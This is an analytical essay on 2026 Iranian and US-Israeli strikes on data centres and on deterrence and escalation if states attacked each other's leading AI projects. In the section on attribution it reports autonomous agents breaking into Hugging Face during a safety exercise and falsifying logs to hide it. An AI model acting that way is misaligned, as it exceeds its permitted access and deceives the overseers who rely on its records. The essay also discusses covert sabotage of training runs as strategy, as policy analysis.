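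The next day a fire broke out at a company's premises in Bahrain. The Interior Ministry blamed "Iranian aggression" but did not name the company, and Amazon declined to comment, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The *Financial Times* identified the site as Amazon's. ACLED also records an Iranian hit on a data centre in Bahrain in the week before the ceasefire of 8 April. CNN dates the attack to 30 April, probably confusing it with the date of AWS's last public update on its Bahrain services. Iranian state media also claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, but in published accounts neither Oracle nor the Emirati authorities support the claim.

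In the early hours of 6 April, an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, Iran's leading science and engineering university. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) blamed the United States and Israel and said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. An economics professor told visiting AP reporters that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). Of the sites hit in 2026, the centre was the closest thing to an AI project. It supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services, according to the Anadolu agency in The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*.

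### The July missiles

Iran claimed another attack on Bahrain's data centres in July, after its fighting with the United States had resumed. On 21 July the Guards said they had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's "central data infrastructure" there and destroyed it. Neither Amazon nor any American or Bahraini official confirmed the attack. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) noted that Amazon's service page could not confirm it either, because the page had listed the Bahrain region as unavailable for months.

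Bloomberg checked the claim a week later. The Guards had released sharp satellite photographs of heavy damage at two sites, in the towns of Askar and Zallaq. Bloomberg compared these with coarser images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme, and found damage in the same places. Its analyst said the images did not show how extensive the damage was. CNN's later description of "extensive damage" therefore goes further than Bloomberg's evidence. Better independent images are scarce because the American government asked the commercial satellite companies Planet Labs and Vantor to limit what they release, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*.

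According to ACLED's dates, reported by Clubic, Iran hit Askar on 18 and 21 July and Zallaq on 22 and 24 July. The Askar site belongs to Batelco, Bahrain's telecommunications company, which houses AWS equipment there.

The table separates what the owner or the host government confirmed from what outsiders could check and what one side in the war claimed.

| Date in 2026 | Site | Owner or host government | Outside evidence | Claim by a side in the war |
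|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS sites, UAE | AWS: drones hit both | Services failed across the region | Iran: the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work |
| 1 March | AWS site, Bahrain | AWS: a drone landed nearby | Services failed | As above |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Iran: a missile hit a bank branch | Press reports of a destroyed data centre | No clear claim of responsibility |
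| 1 April | AWS site, Bahrain | Bahrain: a fire at an unnamed company; Amazon silent | Press report; ACLED records a hit that week | Iran had threatened American technology companies the day before |
| 2 April | Oracle site, Dubai | No confirmation | None | Iran: its forces attacked it |
| 6 April | Sharif University, Tehran | University: servers and data destroyed | Reporters visited the campus | Israel: it would attack military sites inside universities |
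| 18 and 21 July | Batelco site housing AWS equipment, Askar | Silent | Satellite images show damage, extent unclear | Iran: cruise missiles destroyed it |
| 22 and 24 July | Amazon site, Zallaq | Silent | Satellite images show damage, extent unclear | Iran: heavy damage |

The record probably has gaps. DW cites evidence from Bellingcat that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down Iranian drone strikes, and ACLED reports that Qatar and the Emirates detained people for filming them. A strike on a data centre could easily have gone unreported if the centre's customers noticed nothing.

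### Iran's reason

Iran said it attacked the data centres because they served the American military. After the March strikes, the Guards said their targets supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. In July they called Amazon a cloud provider for American military intelligence.

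This is largely true of Amazon as a company. It shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *The Washington Post* reported that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war, and Claude runs on AWS. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) concludes that "the same cloud" hosted Gulf banks and processed targeting data at the same time.

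But AWS has 39 regions, only three of them in the Middle East, and none of this evidence shows that the military work ran in the buildings Iran hit, so "the same cloud" may mean only the same company. Republic World says that AI models of this kind usually run on secure AWS servers that hold secret government data, which suggests they were on separate machines from the Gulf's banking apps. The Pentagon has not said whether the March strikes affected its operations, and it would have reason to keep quiet either way. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres are not labelled as holding military data and can hold both military and civilian data.

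Iran's reason explains the July strikes less well than the March strikes. AWS's Bahrain region had been out of service for months, so new damage could interrupt little military or civilian work there. Iran may have wanted to stop the repairs, or believed that the Americans were still using some of the equipment. In July Iran also said it was retaliating for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in south-western Iran. Mail.ru's *КСИР атаковал дата-центр Amazon в Бахрейне в ответ на удар США* dates that strike to the night before 19 July. Iran had first hit Askar on 18 July, probably before the strike on Darkhovin, so retaliation may explain the second attack on the site but not the first.

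Economic pressure explains the choice of target at least as well as the military reason does. Iran spent much of the war attacking refineries, ports and hotels in states that hosted American forces, and data centres were expensive, hard to hide and central to those states' plans for their economies after oil. The military reason made the attacks easier to justify in public, whether or not Iran's commanders believed it.

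Israel gave a similar reason for bombing Iranian universities, saying it would attack military infrastructure inside them, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Sharif's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said instead that the enemy "did not want us to achieve AI technology", in an interview summarised in Briefly's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*. He could not have known the attackers' motive, and by his own count more than 30 other educational institutions had already been hit. A general campaign against universities would explain the strike on Sharif without any special interest in AI.

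### What the strikes did to the Gulf's plans

More than six months after the first attack, the Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Amazon had restored five computing services at each, while more than 130 in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain remained disrupted, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times.

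Some customers lost their data. In an update on 15 September, AWS said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted" at local data centres (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). The damage had spread across several availability zones, which was more than the system was designed to withstand. Customers who had kept copies in other countries could recover. Recovery was harder for Emirati companies, because the UAE generally requires them to keep data in the country. The government has since let some of them move it abroad.

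The strikes also made insurance for data centres more expensive and harder to get. An American insurance broker told CNN that some clients were reconsidering their projects and some insurers did not want the risk. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) finds that a data centre in the Emirates would earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the capital cost each year. The *Journal* estimates that an AI data centre costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt of power it draws, so insurance at that rate would cost at least $250 million a year per gigawatt. Before the war, the Emirates could connect a 100-megawatt data centre in about 22 months, two months faster than the United States. A six-month delay would put them four months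 behind.

The largest project at risk is an AI campus in Abu Dhabi planned to draw 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster backed by OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and a threat to attack it. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirates were revising them. Four of the six said the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. The authorities were also considering air defences and putting some buildings underground. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presented the Reuters report as a victory, although Reuters could not establish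 how close the Emirates were to a final plan.

OpenAI had agreed to be the campus's first tenant and eventually take a fifth of its capacity, but by September it had not signed a lease, according to the *Journal*'s sources. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress. Problems other than the drone strikes may also have delayed the lease. American officials had held up exports of AI chips to the Emirates long before the war, and only a first batch had reached G42 when Washington lifted most of the restrictions in July 2026.

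The attacks have not driven investors out of the Gulf. Amazon and Microsoft still planned to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft was building one in Abu Dhabi. The Middle East Institute argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors away and failed. An adviser to data-centre operators says in The Nightly's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026) that local investors are undeterred but foreign ones are divided. His more cautious account seems closer to the evidence. The attacks have made Gulf data centres more expensive and changed how the Emirates plan to build them, but cheap energy and state money still attract companies.

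### Heavier weapons, smaller effects

Iran's attacks appear to have grown if measured by its weapons, which became heavier. It used drones in March and April and, by its own account, cruise missiles in July. The attacks also became more concentrated, with four hits on two sites within a week.

The July missiles caused less visible disruption than the March drones. A few drones in March stopped banking apps across several countries and disabled two AWS regions for more than half a year. The July missiles hit a region that was already out of service, and no new outage followed. Independent images cannot show whether the missiles destroyed more equipment than the drones had. The Guards published photographs, which suggests they knew few people would otherwise notice the damage.

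It is also doubtful that Iran chose missiles to outdo its earlier strikes on data centres. It had fired ballistic missiles at the Gulf states from the first day of the war, so a cruise missile was ordinary for the conflict, even though it was heavier than the weapons Iran had previously used on data centres. In July Iran was also attacking Bahrain, which hosts the main American naval base in the region, harder than Kuwait or Jordan. The strikes on data centres may have been heavier simply because Iran was bombarding Bahrain more heavily.

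The two strikes on Iranian data centres are too few and too different to show a trend. The first destroyed a bank building and the second a computing centre at Sharif University. According to Middle East Eye, Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, accused the United States of hitting Sharif with a bunker-buster, a bomb designed to penetrate buried structures. That would be an unusually heavy weapon for a university building, but his claim is unconfirmed.

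### Who protested, and about what

If the normalisation claim is right, protest should have weakened as the strikes went on. In Bahrain, official statements did become sparser. In early March, AWS described the damage in detail. In April, the Interior Ministry denounced Iranian aggression but would not name the company. In July, Amazon, the Bahraini government's communications office, the Pentagon and US Central Command all declined to comment on the damage.

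But the silence in July is weak evidence that people had stopped minding. By then there were military reasons not to tell Iran what its missiles had hit, and Amazon needed to reassure its customers. Amazon had also had to explain the outage in March, but by July the service had been down since the spring, so its failure needed no new explanation.

The strike on Sharif University suggests the opposite. It came five weeks after the first data-centre strike and drew much louder protest. Iranians of all political camps condemned it, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026), and an American congresswoman also criticized it. They were angry about the bombing of a university, and few of them mentioned data centres. In a letter, the university asked academics elsewhere to help prevent the "normalization" of attacks on educational sites.

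People likewise objected to the Bank Sepah strike as an attack on a bank and its staff. There seems to have been no recognised limit on attacking data centres as such, so repeated strikes had little to erode. Following Schelling's argument about obvious stopping places, the reason may be that data centres don't stand out as something to spare in the way that universities and hospitals do. A data centre can serve a bank, an army and a food-delivery company at once, and few people know where it is.

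How readily Iran ordered such attacks is a better measure than protest, though not a decisive one. The next confirmed hit came a month after the first strikes. In July, Iran attacked Askar ten days after heavy fighting resumed, then struck three more times in six days. This could mean the decision had become easier, although Iran had hardly hesitated to begin with, since its first strikes came on the second day of the war.

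### Replies to a data-centre strike

Only one strike on a data centre, the attack on Bank Sepah, drew a reply that clearly referred to it. Within hours, Iran's military command declared banks linked to the United States and Israel to be targets, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*. Two days later, a drone hit Dubai's financial centre, where Goldman Sachs has offices, and caused minor damage to one building (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Iran replied to an attack on a bank by threatening banks and then hitting the banking district of an American ally, and its reply did less visible damage than the original attack. This matches Iran's practice with refineries and metal plants.

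CNN writes that the United States "responded" to Iran's strikes on data centres by attacking an Iranian one, but does not name the site or give a date. If CNN means the attack on Bank Sepah, the evidence that it was a response is weak. The bank paid the salaries of the armed forces and the Guards, which made it a useful target regardless of Iran's strikes. An apparent cyberattack had also disrupted Bank Sepah and another state bank, Bank Melli, the day before, which suggests that someone was already targeting Iranian banks.

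The American military did not mention data centres when it explained its strikes in July. *US says it completed latest strikes against Iran* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that on 20 July, two days after the first hit on Askar, the military said it was protecting commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. It gave the same reason on 23 July in *U.S. Concludes 13th Night of Strikes on Iranian Military Targets* (CENTCOM, 2026), by which time Iran had hit the two Bahraini sites three times. On 29 July American forces briefly broke a pause that had begun five days earlier. *U.S. Strikes IRGC Targets After Attempted Iranian Attacks* (CENTCOM, 2026) describes that attack as a response to missiles fired at American troops the previous day, all of which were intercepted. Washington therefore responded to the intercepted missiles because they were aimed at its troops, but did not cite the missiles that had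 damaged an American company's equipment.

Bahrain reportedly struck Iran in secret that month. The Emirates responded to the threat against their data centres mainly by redesigning them. They had many other attacks to deal with, since Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the country during the war and only two are known to have hit data centres.

### Why this is a weak test

All of these strikes took place during a war that had begun for other reasons. A government already bombing its enemy does not need to decide whether a damaged data centre justifies retaliation. In peacetime, the same attack could be the most serious event of the year, and the victim would have to respond or be seen not to respond.

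Most of the strikes also hit countries that were not Iran's main enemies. Neither claim is easy to test when one state suffers the damage, a company owns the equipment and an ally does most of the fighting. The Emirates and Bahrain wanted the war to end, Amazon could only repair its buildings or leave, and the United States had its own priorities.

The sites in the Gulf were also commercial cloud centres, and published accounts do not suggest that any of them was training the most capable AI models. Iran threatened Stargate UAE, which could one day do such work, but is not known to have hit it. The attack on Sharif was closer to a strike on advanced AI development, because it damaged Iran's national AI effort inside Iran. But Iran's AI programme was far from the world's most advanced, and the ceasefire took effect two days after the attack, which left Iran little time to retaliate for that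 strike specifically.

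## Would a strike on a leading AI project set off the same growth?

No state or group has attacked a leading AI project, meaning a state's or company's effort to build the most capable AI systems. Such an attack would differ in kind from the data-centre strikes of 2026. Some strategists expect one, and a few want governments to threaten it. Any prediction of the victim's response is an inference from these strategists' arguments and from how governments have responded to other attacks.

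### The proposal to deter by sabotage

The best-known version comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a founder of Scale AI). Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. Rivals would fear that a state with sole control of it might invent weapons that overcome their nuclear deterrents, or that a state might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to success. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

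The attacks would escalate in steps. Spying comes first, because a state has to know how far its rival has got. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in a series whose authors speak only for themselves, lists the later steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the supply of AI chips and suggests that states may drift into this kind of standoff by default.

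Hendrycks and his co-authors expect restraint mainly because AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are hard to put underground because of their size and heat. Security at most AI companies is also lax. A government that expects a rival to wreck its project has less reason to race. Mild early sabotage would show that government that worse could follow, while it still had time to back down. Under that pressure, both sides might accept inspections that neither would offer freely.

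Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation, MAIM relies on pre-emption, with the rival attacking before the project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt but not reassuring, because a much larger war followed the American bombing of June 2025, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. MAIM also explains the first attack much better than the second, because its reasoning does not depend on what the victim does next.

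### What the critics dispute

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks suggests the trigger should be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI's essay objects that this leaves almost no time to react, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack, much like Schelling's child wading into the water. The line may already be blurring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that outsiders would also struggle to see how far a rival had gone.

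Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that vague threats can still deter. For example, American generals have indicated that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But a rival's research methods are hard to recognise, unlike a national blackout, so the example does little to settle the dispute over thresholds.

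Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is also in dispute. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney say they think the difficulty of attribution makes sabotage a poorer deterrent than nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fear of sabotage can discourage a project whoever might be responsible. That is true before an attack, but afterwards the victim has to decide whom to hit, so attribution matters far more to the growth of retaliation than to the original deterrent.

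Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND first raised the objection about haste in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other obsessively and could easily misread what it saw. They added that abandoning a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument from game theory, that threats of mutual sabotage never settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side can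 do better by changing only its own.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early, but they blame this danger on the race to superintelligence rather than on their proposal. They are probably right about the source of the danger, but a government that has publicly promised to attack will find it harder to wait for better intelligence.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney puts rough odds on the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay the American effort by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The same odds imply a 17 percent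 chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the case in which retaliation could grow. Delaney does not calculate this second figure, and his odds are personal judgements.

### Six differences from Iran and Israel

The table compares the Iran–Israel exchanges with a strike by one nuclear-armed state on another's leading AI project. The last column is inference.

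| | Iran and Israel since April 2024 | Strike on a leading AI project | Likely effect on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Israel only, undeclared | Both sides | Limits the largest replies, but makes mistakes far worse |
| Agreed limit | A recognised one, until April 2024 | None | Makes overreaction more likely |
| Attacker's identity | Usually obvious | Obvious for missiles, doubtful for sabotage | Delays or shrinks replies; some may hit the wrong party |
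| Victim's loss | Mainly people, weapons and buildings | Time in a race | Pushes towards fast, heavy replies |
| Purpose | Display in some strikes, damage in others | To disable | Makes the first blow heavier; reduces replies made for show |
| Outside restraint | The United States could restrain Israel | No power could restrain both | Removes a brake |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the restraining effect of nuclear weapons as a formula. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. The attacker loses I by striking and suffers further damage D if the strike fails. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than [I + (1 − π)D] / π. With invented values of 10 for I, 100 for D and 0.5 for π, the prize must exceed 120. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to cut π to 0.1, the prize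 must exceed 1,000.

The same paper argues that this protection disappears in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. It assumes that once one side has AGI, the other can no longer retaliate. If a country attacked a rival's unfinished project, the victim would still have all its missiles, but on the paper's assumption the attacker's own missiles would be worthless if the project succeeded. How far nuclear weapons restrained the attacker would then depend on whether its leaders believed that. Rendall and colleagues cite one reason to doubt it, the political scientist James Fearon's argument that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat the countermeasures a nuclear power could take.

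India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, yet their strikes on each other grew larger over four days in 2025. Nuclear weapons therefore do not stop retaliation from growing below the nuclear level. They may have helped keep the escalation short, but the ceasefire had other causes too.

The lack of an agreed limit is a clearer reason to expect larger replies. In April 2024 both Iran and Israel knew which line Iran had crossed, and Israel could choose a reply that was plainly small. Governments don't agree on whether wrecking an AI training site is more like hacking a company or bombing an air base. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack may seem graver than the attacker intended. Israel seems to have made a similar misjudgment when it struck Damascus in April 2024.

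A government that is unsure who carried out an attack has a reason to wait, but the possible attackers now include AI agents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. An intrusion at an AI laboratory could therefore come from a rival state, criminals, or another laboratory's software acting without orders. A government under pressure to respond might blame the rival state whichever was responsible.

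The loss of time is probably the strongest pressure towards larger retaliation. Iran could leave Israel's October 2024 strike unanswered because it could hope to replace radars and fuel mixers later. A project that loses six months may lose the race, so its government would have a reason to slow the rival at once. That reason weakens if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually, unevenly and through many small advances, because no single delay would decide the outcome. The reply depends on which of these the victim's leaders believe, and they may not have a settled view.

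An attacker that wanted to stop an AI project would try to do real damage, so its first strike would be heavier than a symbolic one. The government it hit might also care less about appearances when it retaliated. Israel chose its targets in October 2024 mostly for their military value, and a government worried about an AI race would probably do the same. It would still face an angry public if missiles had landed on its soil, and any sensible plan would have to account for that.

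No government could restrain both Washington and Beijing as the United States has restrained Israel, but a mediator is not always needed. Iran and Pakistan stopped trading strikes in January 2024 without one. The comparison suggests that early replies would be fast and heavy and that leaders would become very cautious as nuclear war came closer, but not that they would reach that point safely.

### Three moves, in the open and in secret

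Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in an AI race, and the front-runner's project is six months ahead of the challenger's. Assume that both nuclear arsenals would survive a surprise attack, that the two states are otherwise at peace, that no outside power can restrain them, and that both believe the race will decide their security. An attack's size is the number of months it delays the other side's project, and the delays add up. Under the growth rule, each reply causes a delay 1.2 times as long as the one before it. All the figures are invented.

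In the open version, the challenger fires conventional missiles at the front-runner's main training site and sets the project back ten months. It claims responsibility and announces that its attack is over. The front-runner is now four months behind. Under the growth rule, the front-runner would retaliate by setting the challenger back 12 months, and the challenger's next attack would set the front-runner back 14.4 months.

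A government that cared only about the race would calculate differently. The front-runner could draw level by delaying the challenger by only four months, and the challenger might then accept a tie. Recovering its old lead would take a ten-month delay, which would put the challenger six months behind again, where it was when it decided to attack. This would renew the original provocation, as Hezbollah's link to the war in Gaza did, and the two states could keep setting each other back ten months at a time without their strikes growing larger.

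In the secret version, the challenger corrupts the front-runner's training software and delays it by two months. If the front-runner mistakes this for an ordinary bug, it counts the blow as zero and does not reply. Suppose its investigators are 60 percent sure the challenger did it, and each state scales its replies to its confidence. The front-runner's reply is then 2 × 1.2 × 0.6, or about 1.4 months, and the challenger's next attack is about 1.0 month. Both states follow the growth rule, but the exchange shrinks because doubt has cut the multiplier from 1.2 to 0.72.

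Suspicion can make the attacks grow instead. A state that finds one act of sabotage will wonder what it has missed, and Delaney points out that China could plant hidden flaws in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. If each side assumes that the true damage is twice what it has found, the multiplier doubles to 1.44. The attacks start to grow when a state believes the true damage is about 1.4 times what it can prove.

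The table gives the delay in months from each attack. The challenger makes the first and third moves.

| Move | Open: growth rule | Open: draw level | Open: recover old position | Secret: count known damage | Secret: suspect double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 14.4 | None | 10 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

In the open version, the growth rule fits the second move best. The front-runner has suffered a public attack, its citizens expect an answer, and the challenger's data centres are obvious targets. The rule fits the third move less well, because there may not be enough large training sites left to cause another 14 months of delay. The challenger would then have to attack power stations, chip factories or researchers. Those attacks would harm many people who had nothing to do with AI, and missiles flying towards a power grid could look like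 the start of a nuclear attack. A single multiplier cannot predict how a government would respond, because fear might make the next reply much smaller or lead someone to fire nuclear weapons early.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides weak evidence that heavy strikes do not make an opponent back down. In its 21 simulated crises, AI models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The models used tactical nuclear weapons on 28 turns that gave the opponent a chance to respond, and the opponent de-escalated after only four of them. The models had no real cities to lose, so human leaders might well behave differently.

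When the strike is secret, the strict growth claim hardly applies, since a state cannot look forceful to the public through an attack it denies. Growth in the last column comes from fear of hidden damage. The nearest evidence is from two tabletop exercises described in MIRI's essay, where the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed, but neither stopped, and the essay calls the result stable. This looks more like normalisation than growth, though the author concedes that the sample is small.

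Secret exchanges may not stay secret. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder, so a state that still wants to enforce its threat might consider missiles. In the scenario, the challenger would then go straight from causing two-month delays to causing a ten-month one, with no gradual growth to warn the front-runner.

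### Limits agreed beforehand

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want the two countries to discuss which activities would justify an attack. Either understanding might help both governments recognise when an attack had gone too far, but the two countries have tried neither, so the evidence comes from other conflicts.

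That evidence is mixed. The unwritten rules between Israel and Hezbollah lasted 17 years, but the June 2026 agreement between Iran and the United States broke down within ten days, partly because the two sides read its terms on shipping differently. An AI agreement with vague terms would invite similar disputes. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) doubts that such limits suit AI, because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap.

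This objection is much stronger against limits on AI development than against a promise not to attack buildings. A government can tell whether a missile has hit its data centre without knowing how capable anyone's AI is. A ban on covert sabotage would be far harder to check. The most workable limit is therefore probably a narrow one on physical attacks against AI sites, although it would not cover covert sabotage. In its essay, MIRI favours restricting AI at an earlier stage, through controls on chip production or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor than research.

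### The US–China incident channel

After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House uses "SI", for super intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing the channel in mid-November.

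Experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to deal mainly with harm that AI systems cause. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other.

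None of this clearly covers a state's deliberate attack on an AI project. The channel could still help in the secret version of the scenario. Before the summit, officials had discussed notifying the other side when an autonomous system did something that could be mistaken for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. If a runaway agent had damaged the front-runner's project, a prompt and believable explanation might prevent retaliation. But a challenger that had ordered the sabotage would presumably give the same explanation, and repeated false explanations would make it harder to believe a true one.

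There is better evidence that communication channels help in general. Iran's message to Washington through the Swiss embassy in January 2020 helped because Iran wanted to stop. In the open version, the challenger could send a similar message after its first strike, but the front-runner would have just lost its lead and might not want to stop. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis, which might at least make such a message easier to trust.

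### Private notice and harder targets

Advance warning probably helped to keep the exchanges over Al Asad and Al Udeid short, but Iran could give it because it did not need to disable either base. An attacker that wanted to destroy a data centre could perhaps give a few hours' notice too, since the staff could leave but could not remove the computers in that time. However, the staff might copy the most valuable models to another site, and the defender's armed forces could prepare to intercept the missiles or strike first. Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack without warning would kill fewer people. This might also make an attack more tempting.

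A state could also announce its own restraint. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that if an American project pauses because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the US government should tell China and offer evidence that China can check. It also advises the government to prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary to threaten strikes, including nuclear ones, on a project that seems close to a decisive advantage. An adversary that believed the project had paused would have much less reason to attack, but no government has tested whether a rival would believe such an announcement.

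Resilience could reduce the need to retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the AI ecosystem more resilient over trying to slow anyone's progress, and Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening its parts. In the scenario, if the front-runner had spread its computers across many sites, the same missiles might set it back two months rather than ten. It would still be four months ahead, and could respond in a small way or not at all.

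Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may take heavy protection as a sign that a state means to race to the end. The rival might then attack before the protection is complete, or use a heavier weapon to cause the same delay. Gradual dispersal by both sides would be less alarming than a sudden move underground by one, but neither would remove the rival's fear of what the leading state was building.
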